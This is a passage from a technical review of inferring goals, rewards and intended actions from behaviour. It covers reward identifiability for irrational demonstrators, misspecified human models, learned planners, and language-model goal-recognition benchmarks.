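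Cloning can avoid this if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies for cloning: predicting several actions at a time and collecting more exploratory data. SAI's training may also have benefited from wide coverage, because its action labels came from many random arm positions as well as those a skilled policy would pass through. The smooth decline in SAI's scores may therefore depend on the choice of training states and on a simulated arm that is easy to control.

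### How fair was the comparison?

The low scores for cloning, GAIL and AIRL are a poor measure of how well they imitate. Each was trained on behaviour from only one task, without labels, so nothing in its data showed that the hand was circling the mirror image of the goal. If the hand starts at the point through which the goal is mirrored, the mirror image is twice as far from the goal as the starting position is, so a perfect imitator would score about −1 once it got there. Cloning scored −0.93 on the reach task, so it may have copied the arm quite well.

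GAIL and AIRL scored even lower, at −1.81 and −1.58. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may violate some of these methods' assumptions, such as GAIL's assumption that a task never ends. A better test of SRI would compare it with meta-IRL, which also learns from many tasks, on noisy behaviour where the hand actually aims for the goal.

SRI and SGI are also hard to compare because SGI used a scripted policy to do the task, while SRI's policies had to learn to move the arm from scratch. On the reach task, SGI scored 0.972 while policies trained on the true reward scored 0.957, so some of SGI's lead over SRI must come from the script. On pick-and-place, the slow script probably held SGI back.

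A fairer test would be to put SGI's predicted coordinates into the simulator's reward function and train a policy on that reward. This would show how much of SGI's advantage with little data comes from inferring a goal and how much from having a ready-made policy.

In each experiment, the same program generated all the training and test behaviour, with the same kind and amount of error. People's gestures are likely to vary more, from person to person and from day to day. The experiments also didn't measure how well any method predicts the demonstrator's next action.

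### When is a reward still worth inferring?

Schwarzer and colleagues argue that a reward is more useful than a set of actions if the environment's dynamics are likely to change, as in the example of the closed park. If one of the arm's motors became weaker, for instance, SAI would keep predicting actions as if the motor had its original strength. They did not test this, but AIRL's transfer experiments support the general idea.

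A learned reward may still fail when the environment changes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward networks by regression on true rewards, much as SRI does, but for one environment at a time. In two simple grid environments, policies trained on the learned rewards did almost as well as those trained on the true ones. However, the networks relied on misleading cues and would fail if the environment changed in certain ways.

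Collecting more data in the same environment may not fix this. Larian, Lin and colleagues prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment involves trade-offs that never arise in the first. For instance, if the training rooms have no rugs, no amount of feedback there will show how much someone minds a robot driving over one.

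Larian and colleagues then tested a method that chooses training environments for the new information they provide about the reward. In two sets of simulated grids, the learned rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour in layouts the method had never used. The same amount of feedback from randomly chosen environments gave worse results. The teacher in these tests knew the true reward and made no mistakes, so real feedback would probably work less well.

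An inferred goal can also remain useful when the dynamics change, if the designer knows how the goal determines the reward. If the robot's motor became weaker, the robot could put SGI's coordinates into the known reward function and train again. SGI loses this advantage only if its output goes straight into a fixed policy, as it did in the experiments. An inferred reward is most useful for tasks that can't be described so compactly, such as tidying a room the way its owner likes it.

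Another reason to infer the reward is that it can be easier to label than the action. Someone may be able to judge how well a robot is doing without knowing which commands to send to its joints. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about language models. Training a reward model and then a policy can't add information to the original data, but it often works better than training the policy directly. They favor the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, which makes the reward model easier to learn.

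This advantage didn't appear in pick-and-place, where SRI needed more data than SAI. SRI's network had to learn many small rewards for approaching and grasping, as well as how to recognise success. A reward for success alone would be simpler to label, but an agent trained on it by reinforcement learning might never learn how to earn it.

Individual rewards may be easier to label, but SRI needs a lot of them. At one label per second, the 8,000 labels in the smallest dataset would take a person a little over two hours, and the full 12.8 million would take 148 days without a break. Because the simulator supplied all the labels, the experiments don't show how accurately people could label rewards.

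The third argument for inferring rewards is that a system trained on action labels can't be expected to do much better than whoever supplied them. Reinforcement learning can find a faster or better way to do a task than any labeller knows. On pick-and-place, SAI never scored above 0.80, while policies trained on the true reward reached 0.90. On reaching, the scripted actions were already so good that reinforcement learning had no advantage.

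| Situation | What to infer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The goal has a short description and the robot can already reach any such goal | Goal | One label per task is enough, and 80 tasks worked well for the robot arm |
| A skilled person or program can label actions, and conditions will stay the same | Intended action | The robot needs no further training |
| Conditions may change, and the designer knows how the goal determines the reward | Goal, for use in that reward function | The robot can retrain without new labels |
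| The goal has no short description, and conditions may change or people can judge the task better than they can do it | Reward | The robot can retrain and may outperform the labellers, but it needs many labels and protection against reward hacking |
| The observer wants to forecast what the agent will do | Next action, learned from recorded behaviour | The intended action leaves out mistakes and gestures |

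## What happens when the demonstrator does not behave as the model assumes?

If the behaviour model is wrong, an observer can predict every action correctly and still infer the wrong reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot rule this out, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations. But some errors in the model do no harm. An observer can also learn how a person's choices depend on what she wants by watching her do tasks where her goals are already known, as long as she makes the same kinds of mistakes in later tasks.

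### Three explanations for one choice

Suppose a woman can have coffee or tea each morning and always takes coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How she chooses | Predicted choice | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Coffee | Coffee |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Coffee | Tea |
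| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "take coffee" | Coffee | Either |

All three predict her next action perfectly, but they imply different intended actions. Watching her for more mornings would not show which is right, even if she sometimes took tea. If she takes coffee on 90% of mornings, she could be noisily rational with a reward 2.2 higher for coffee than for tea, or noisily anti-rational with a reward 2.2 higher for tea.

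The same construction works for any deterministic policy $\pi$. Let $R_\pi(s,a)$ be 1 if $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward under $R_\pi$ will follow $\pi$. So will an agent that minimises $-R_\pi$, or one that has no preferences and just follows $\pi$. Every reward function fits the behaviour, because the agent might ignore its reward.

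Cao and colleagues showed that varied environments narrow the set of possible rewards when the observer knows the behaviour model. Varied environments don't help when the model is unknown, because an anti-rational agent with reward $-R$ behaves exactly like a rational agent with reward $R$ in every environment.

A helper can't protect itself fully by being cautious either. Suppose each drink's reward lies between −1 and 1. If the helper brings coffee, it may lose as much as 2 compared with the better drink. If it tosses a coin to choose, it may still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, for any policy the helper adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

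### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

If a woman always chooses coffee over tea, it seems simpler to suppose that she likes coffee than that she wants tea and always chooses badly. To test this intuition, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the reward function and the planner, their term for the behaviour model.

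Suppose the shortest program for the true explanation is 10,000 bits long. Applying that explanation's planner to its reward gives the person's policy, so a program for the policy needs at most 10,000 bits plus a few instructions. A few more instructions turn that policy into the indifferent explanation, or into one of those based on $R_\pi$. So none of these can be much longer than the true explanation, and they may be much shorter. Reversing both the true reward and planner also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't distinguish a wish for coffee from a wish to avoid it.

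Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the true explanation is considerably longer than the false ones because it has to include how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's purchases would have to include such details, while the indifferent explanation only has to include the purchases.

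Program length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the true explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, so their result covers only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They also consider counting a program's running time, or requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but neither change rules out the false explanations.

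The result doesn't make reward inference hopeless, because people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they reason.

The process that produced a choice may also provide evidence about the demonstrator's goal. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, and judge from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has an even better hand. If an observer could see that her decision procedure calls only when the cards favour her, the first motive would be much more plausible. But the observer would have to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

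Assuming that a person is rational isn't enough to infer her goal if her beliefs are also unknown. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs. The woman might believe, for instance, that taking tea even once would make her goal impossible to reach. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such explanations are often useful, but their framework cannot yet rank them below sensible ones.

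### Which errors are harmless?

Most IRL methods avoid these problems by assuming that people are optimal or noisily optimal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a person can depart from such an assumption before the inferred reward is wrong. Let $f$ be the assumed behaviour model, $g$ the true one and $R$ the true reward. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward $\hat R$ that satisfies

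$$f(\hat R) = g(R).$$

A wrong model of the person's behavior is harmless if the inferred reward $\hat R$ is always equivalent to her true reward $R$. Skalse and Abate consider an assumed model $f$ that would give an equivalent reward if it were correct. They prove that using $f$ when she actually behaves according to $g$ is harmless exactly when $g(R) = f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that turns every reward function into an equivalent one. This means that she must behave as the model predicts for a reward equivalent to her own.

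Two reward functions can be equivalent in a weaker or a stricter sense. In the weaker sense, they need only have the same optimal policies. In the stricter sense, they must rank all policies in the same order, which happens exactly when they differ by a positive scale factor, by bonuses that cancel out along a route (such as those for entering and leaving a district), or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

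Misjudging how consistent a demonstrator is can be harmless. If a noisily rational demonstrator's choices are twice as sensitive to reward as the observer assumes, the observer infers rewards twice as large, which leaves the ranking of policies the same.

Misjudging the demonstrator's patience is more serious. Suppose she can have a reward of 4 now or a reward of 10 two steps later, and her discount factor is 0.5. The later reward is worth 2.5 to her now, so if she is noisily rational, she takes the immediate one with probability 0.82. An observer who knows that the immediate reward is 4 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer from her choices that the later reward is $2.5/0.81$, or about 3.1. A robot using this estimate would give her the reward of 4 instead of the reward of 10, even if it could give her either one immediately.

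According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate also found that a model of noisy rationality identifies the right optimal policies only if the person takes optimal actions most often. The impatient woman does not meet this condition when the true discount factor is 0.9. Both standards of equivalence compare policies only in a given environment, so an error that is harmless there may matter after the environment changes.

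### How much damage can a small error do?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of a person's behavior leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. The observer chooses the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most likely under the model. The paper measures the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's true policy, which is how much lower the log-probability of her actions is, on average, under the model than under that policy.

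One negative result applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any recorded dataset, the demonstrator's true policy can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead to a very large error in the inferred parameters. This can happen even when the recorded actions are the most likely ones under the true policy.

The proof changes the true policy only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over turns between 0 and 1, the recorded turn is 0.31274, and the true policy has a spike there that is a thousand times as high but only a millionth wide. The spike contains a thousandth of the probability, so the two policies are almost identical overall. But they give very different likelihoods for the recorded turn, and the observer uses those likelihoods to infer the reward. Hong and colleagues consider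 such cases unlikely in practice, because the person would have to favour one exact action over nearly identical ones.

They also prove a positive result for policies that respond smoothly to the reward. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters, $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the true policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big],$$

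where the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. The condition is roughly that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. It seems natural, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

If $c$ is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the typical error may require a quarter of the divergence. Hong and colleagues also found that small model errors did not cause large reward errors in grids and a lunar landing game, including with real human data. But a small error in the reward can still ruin a policy, as SRI's failures in pick-and-place showed.

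### Mistakes can make a reward easier to infer

Many different preferences can lead a perfectly rational person to make the same choices. If she always takes the drink she prefers, we can't tell whether she values coffee 1 unit or 3 units more than the alternative. A noisily rational person would take coffee 73% of the time if the difference were 1 unit and 95% of the time if it were 3. With enough observations, we could estimate how strongly she prefers coffee from how often she takes the other drink.

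*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in some environments rational behaviour contains no information about the reward, while noisily rational behaviour identifies it completely. The paper also simulates eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, in 20 small random environments. Seven of the eight could make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the irrationality had the right strength and the observer modelled it correctly.

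In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars no matter how much she valued speed, while one who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she valued speed enough. An observer tried to infer which of four candidate rewards the driver had. Its average log loss was 1.383 for the far-sighted driver, barely better than the 1.386 from guessing, and 0.690 for the short-sighted one. It therefore typically gave the true reward a probability of 25% for the far-sighted driver and 50% for the short-sighted one.

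The benefit depends on the observer knowing about the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer instead assumed noisy rationality, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, the random environments had 64 equally likely rewards, so an observer that lowered the true reward's probability from 1.6% to 1% would have a worse log loss than one that kept its prior.

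An observer with a roughly correct model of the person's bias often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. In many cases it needed to know only the type of bias, not its strength. It even did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting when the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. All of these people were simulated, partly because researchers can't see a real person's reward function to check the answer.

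### Modelling mistaken beliefs

Someone who lands a spacecraft too fast may want a soft landing but underestimate gravity. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that such a person acts nearly optimally given her beliefs about how the world works. Their method learns those beliefs from tasks with known rewards, then uses them to infer what she wants in new tasks.

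Let $T$ be the transition probabilities she believes in. For each known task $i$, with reward $R_i$, the method fits action values $Q_i$ and the corresponding noisily rational policy $\pi_i$, while all the tasks share the same $T$. It minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} -\log \pi_i(a \mid s) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2,$$

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

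The log-probabilities favour values that explain her recorded actions. The penalty, weighted by $\rho$, favours values that follow from the known reward and the beliefs attributed to her, because $\delta_i$ is the error in the soft Bellman equation.

One known task isn't enough to infer the demonstrator's beliefs, because any action makes sense if she expected it to take her straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. They can also restrict her beliefs to results that some action could really produce. These restrictions exclude many of the strange beliefs that McGregor and colleagues' theorem allows.

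In a simulated grid, standard maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the reward of a user with false beliefs, but succeeded when given the beliefs the new method had learned. Learning the beliefs and the reward together, with no known rewards, worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Reddy and colleagues then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game where players fire thrusters to land between two flags. The method learned a version of the physics from their unassisted play, and this version ran more slowly than the real game. During assisted play, the system inferred where each player expected an action to take the lander, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game.

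Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with this help. Although the system often replaced the button a player pressed, players' agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Their agreement that the game carried out their actions rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not a significant change.

This is indirect evidence that the method learned the players' real beliefs, which nobody could observe. The assistance also made the lander move 30% more slowly on average, and a slower lander may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The model of the game's physics had only seven adjustable numbers. The method also assumes that a player's beliefs stay fixed, which is more plausible for people with some practice than for beginners.

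### Learning the planner

A designer who builds one bias into the model may choose the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumes she overvalues immediate rewards might instead conclude that she enjoys writing late at night.

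Shah and colleagues train a neural network $f_\theta$ to act as the planner, so that it can learn whatever bias the data contain. The network takes a map $w$ and a reward function $r$ and outputs a policy. It is a value iteration network, whose layers imitate the repeated calculations of an ordinary planner. With known rewards $r_i$ and observed policies $\pi_i$, the first step is to fit the planner:

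$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w_i, r_i), \pi_i\big).$$

On a new map, the method keeps the planner fixed and searches for the reward that would make it reproduce the new behaviour:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(w, r), \pi\big).$$

Both steps use gradient descent. A second version of the method does not need known rewards. It first trains the planner on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour. This version assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal.

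The benchmark uses random grids of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or penalty on seven of the squares. It has six types of simulated demonstrator. One is optimal, and another is myopic and sees only nearby rewards. Two discount the future hyperbolically, so a small reward close by can tempt them away from a larger one. The naive one gives in, while the sophisticated one foresees the temptation and takes a detour to avoid it. Of the last two, one is overconfident and the other underconfident that their moves will succeed. Each type also has a noisy version, which makes 12 demonstrators in total.

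The score is the true reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. These are some of the results, all using the same kind of network as the planner:

| Demonstrator | Planner trained on optimal agents | Planner trained on noisily rational agents | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned without known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
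| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either kind of rationality, though not for every demonstrator. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the network was only an approximate planner. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%. They conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

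The exact planner beat the planner learned from known rewards for all six noise-free demonstrators, but it scored only 8.7% for the optimal demonstrator with noise. Across all 12 demonstrators, the exact planner averaged 71.9% and the learned planner averaged 89.5%.

The benchmark also contains a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards together without first training the planner on optimal agents. For the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted 72.4% of actions on new maps with the same rewards and different walls, more than any other method, but the reward it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the actions, but its inferred reward earned 98.1% of the maximum. High accuracy is difficult in these grids because several actions are often equally good. The joint version's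 reward score was 2.6% for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that its inferred reward hardly depended on whose behaviour it had seen.

### Skipping the planner

SRI uses the same kind of labelled data to learn the reverse mapping, directly from behaviour to reward. In 2026, Schwarzer and colleagues reran the benchmark and compared SRI with the planner learned from known rewards, using Shah and colleagues' original code for the planner. SRI matched or beat the planner for all 12 demonstrators and scored close to the maximum for each.

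The benchmark supplies a demonstrator's complete policy instead of a few trajectories, so Schwarzer and colleagues changed SRI's network. For each square, the changed network received the probability of every action, the square's coordinates and whether there was a wall. It then predicted the rewards of all the squares at once. Each of the 30 trials used 5,000 tasks for training, 2,000 for choosing the best version of the network and 1,000 for testing.

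They suggest that SRI did better because it doesn't have to approximate the demonstrator's planning and then search for a reward through that approximation. The result is good evidence that inferring rewards in these grids doesn't require a separate planner, but it is weaker evidence about people, because an observer never sees their complete policies.

Skipping the planner also limits prediction. An observer with a learned planner and an inferred reward can forecast what a biased person will do on a new map, including their mistakes, but SRI's reward alone doesn't allow this.

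### What the labelled data assume

Labels can rule out the anti-rational explanation. If people who are known to prefer coffee usually take coffee, the observer can infer that a new person who takes it probably prefers it too. But this only works if the labels are correct. Chan and colleagues note that when researchers ask people for their reward functions, the answers may be distorted by the same biases the researchers are trying to study. A game has its own reward, but that reward may leave out some of what players care about, as in Minecraft.

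The labels also help only if people's biases carry over to new tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. Someone may plan carefully at work but, like the walker in GRAIL, walk home by habit.

Suppose that people in the training data take the drink they prefer 95% of the time, and that coffee and tea are equally popular. The observer will assign a 95% probability that a new person who takes coffee prefers it. Now suppose that one in five of the people it observes later is a host who tries to leave the drink they prefer for a guest, but takes it by mistake 5% of the time. The correct probability is then 77%. The observer may detect a change if people start to behave in ways that never occurred in training, but a host who takes coffee looks the same as someone who prefers it. The observer would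 need new labels of people's preferences to discover the difference.

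## Can pretrained language models infer goals and predict actions without a reward model?

A pretrained language model can often recognise goals and predict actions without a reward model. Such a model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it learns a lot about what people and programs tend to do. It may therefore need only one demonstration, or none, and can suggest goals that nobody listed in advance. Its first guess is often wrong, but systems that reasoned at length or checked the guesses against the observed behaviour were much more accurate. Most of the tests used familiar kinds of task, so it can be hard to tell whether a model inferred the answer or recalled it from training.

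### Choosing a goal from a list

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the kind of problem that planner-based recognisers solve. "Zero-shot" means the models received no worked examples or extra training. Each prompt contained the rules of a planning domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. The model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to one, and return the highest-scoring goal or goals.

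The four domains were block stacking, a simple campus domain with two candidate goals, package delivery by truck, and dock robots. The models received between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions. Below 100%, the actions came from random points in the plan, so there could be gaps anywhere. There were 429 problems at each level below 100%, and 163 with the full plan.

The comparison method, by Pereira and colleagues, uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the observer has already seen. If the observer has seen four of a goal's ten landmarks, the goal's score is 0.4.

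In the table, the first number is accuracy, the share of problems where the true goal was among the goals the model returned. The second is precision, which gives a model a quarter of a point if it returns four goals and one is right.

| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8%, 39.4% | 67.3%, 27.6% | 47.3%, 14.9% | 44.3%, 16.4% | 3.0%, 3.0% |
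| 50% | 69.0%, 63.7% | 76.7%, 54.3% | 45.5%, 32.1% | 36.4%, 22.6% | 6.8%, 6.3% |
| 100% | 98.8%, 89.1% | 96.9%, 94.2% | 78.5%, 66.3% | 44.8%, 32.1% | 24.5%, 23.9% |

Given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS included the right goal more often than the landmark method did, but its precision was lower because it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. From the same share of the actions, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than picking goals at random, which would give a precision of about 10%.

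Gusmão and colleagues suggest that a model that uses the evidence would improve as it saw more actions, while one relying only on background knowledge would give much the same answers. GPT-OSS was clearly making inferences by this standard. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, which they interpret as a failure to use the evidence. However, its precision doubled because it returned fewer goals and was right just as often, so it must have used the extra actions to some extent.

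They also suggest that background knowledge was enough in the campus domain, where GPT-4o's accuracy was 100% throughout. But when GPT-4o saw 10% of the actions, it returned an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals, so it had little chance of leaving out the correct one.

An observer who sees the full plan only has to work through the actions and check which goal they achieve. GPT-4o's errors on full plans probably come from losing track of the objects, not from a lack of knowledge about goals. GPT-5.4 made this kind of mistake too. In one problem, it was given every action but worked out the wrong final stack of ten blocks.

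GPT-OSS, a small model that runs on a single graphics card, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests, probably because it reasoned for longer. It produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. Models were prompted to give their scores before their explanation, so a model that didn't reason first had to score the goals without working through the problem. GPT-5.4 might have done much better with more reasoning.

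The prompt also didn't mention that actions could be missing. Some answers treated the gaps as proof that the plan was impossible. In one such case GPT-OSS gave every goal the same score, and in another Qwen refused to answer. Qwen often returned nothing, so its results are a poor measure of how well it recognises goals.

Familiarity could still explain part of GPT-OSS's success, because block stacking is common in the text that language models learn from. Earlier studies cited by Gusmão and colleagues found that language models plan much worse when unfamiliar names replace the usual ones for actions and objects. Nobody has yet repeated these goal recognition tests with the names changed, so although GPT-OSS evidently used the actions it was given, it may need familiar words to do so.

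### Proposing goals and checking them with a planner

A system can also use a language model to propose candidate goals and a planner to score them. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) show one to three demonstrations to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model writes several short Python programs, each describing what the demonstrator might be trying to do. One program might find all the utensils in a scene, sort them by size and require each to end up upright in a pot, in that order. A robot can run the same program in a different kitchen, with a planner working out the movements.

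This is a hybrid, because it keeps the Bayesian likelihood. For a program $E$ and demonstrations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ that begin in scenes $s_1, \dots, s_K$,

$$P(E \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_K) \propto P(E) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(\tau_k \mid s_k, E).$$

The language model's choice of programs mostly serves as the prior $P(E)$. The planner supplies the likelihood, much as in Bayesian inverse planning. The system doesn't learn a reward function, but its designers have to set costs. In the two-dimensional tests, these were the distance moved and a penalty for each grasp.

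The likelihood assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational twice, first in choosing a strategy and then in carrying it out. To put a mug on a coaster, someone could move the mug straight there or pull the coaster closer first. The planner samples $N$ ways of carrying out each strategy, with costs $c_j$, and computes

$$F = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\, e^{-\beta c_j}\Big),$$

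where $v_j$ is 1 if the attempt works and 0 if it doesn't. Strategies with a lower $F$ are more likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 1. If every sampled way of moving the mug works and costs 3, then $F$ is 3. If only one in a hundred ways of pulling the coaster works, at a cost of 1, then $F$ is about 5.6. The model therefore expects people to prefer the reliable strategy, even though the other could be cheaper with luck.

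A program also gains support if it explains something that would otherwise be a coincidence. Suppose only 2% of the efficient ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout. If the demonstrator keeps it upright, the odds of a program that requires this over one that doesn't rise by a factor of 50. After three such demonstrations, the factor is 125,000. A program that requires something that was only a coincidence can gain support in the same way, so it helps to use several demonstrations in different scenes.

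The planner's scores and error reports then go back to the language model, which revises its programs. In one case, its first program put the utensils away before the other items. The planner reported that the order was reversed in the demonstration, and the model corrected the program. But the system can only choose among programs that the model proposes, so its answer, the best of a small pool, may still be wrong.

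Zandonati and colleagues first tested the method on 35 two-dimensional tasks, such as moving the largest triangle to one corner and the other triangles to another. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the full system with the same model revising its own programs without the planner's scores. These are the success rates in new scenes:

| Type of task | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without planner scores |
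|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| Spatial, with steps such as counting or conditions | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

Because both versions used the same language model, familiarity with the tasks can't explain the difference. Two more demonstrations raised the success rate on spatial tasks by 28 points with the planner's scores but only 4 points without them. The language model could evidently propose sensible goals but was poor at using new evidence to choose between them.

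The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro with a real robot arm on four longer tasks, such as sorting blocks into bowls of the same colour. The system found the right program for three of the four tasks from a single demonstration. Its plans for new scenes were correct 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate after three demonstrations was 10%, and the model never found the right program. Four tasks are too few for precise estimates, and the arm missed or dropped some objects while carrying out the plans.

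A serious limitation of the method is that it can't infer a goal the demonstrator never achieves, because it gives every program that requires that goal a likelihood of zero. If someone hovers a mug over a coaster and then puts it down elsewhere, the system rules out that they were trying to put it on the coaster. It therefore couldn't interpret the gestures that Schwarzer and colleagues used, or recognize the goal behind failed attempts to pull a toy apart, as 18-month-olds did. It can still infer the goal if the demonstrator makes a mistake and later corrects it.

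### Writing programs that predict actions

Much everyday behaviour follows a routine, so an observer may be able to predict it without knowing the goal. A driver can expect a pedestrian to wait for the green light without knowing where she is going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called ROTE. Given an agent's observed actions, a language model writes Python programs that could have produced them, such as "move left until you reach a wall, then move right".

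Each program predicts a single action in each situation. ROTE gives that action a probability of $1-\epsilon$ and divides $\epsilon$ equally among the others, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each program. With six possible actions and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the action the program predicts has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other five has a probability of 0.02. A program that matches all 20 observed actions is therefore $45^2$, or 2,025, times as likely as one that misses two, if they were equally likely to begin with. ROTE's forecast averages the programs' predictions, weighted by the probability of each program.

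Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten scripted agents in a grid with coloured blocks, and on ten people who acted out the same scripts. They also used Partnr, a household simulator, where the task was to predict which of 19 high-level actions an agent controlled by a language model would take next. The table compares ROTE with a language model that predicts the action directly, and with AutoToM, which uses a language model to suggest goals and beliefs for inverse planning. It shows the best result for each method across three small open models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, its coding version and Llama-3.1-8B:

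| Agents | Prediction | ROTE | Direct prompting | AutoToM | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents | Several steps | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% | 17% |
| People following scripts | Several steps | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 17% |
| Household agents | Next action | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% | 5% |

AutoToM's results are weak evidence against inverse planning. It scored zero in all three tests with both DeepSeek models, which is worse than guessing and suggests that those models failed to produce usable output.

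ROTE was also significantly more accurate than behavioural cloning in every test. In the grid, the cloning network had trained on about 900 trajectories from the same ten scripted agents, while ROTE was given only the beginning of the trajectory it had to predict. But the network learned from images, and ROTE worked from text. The household test was a more even comparison, because the cloning model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on written descriptions of scenes and actions.

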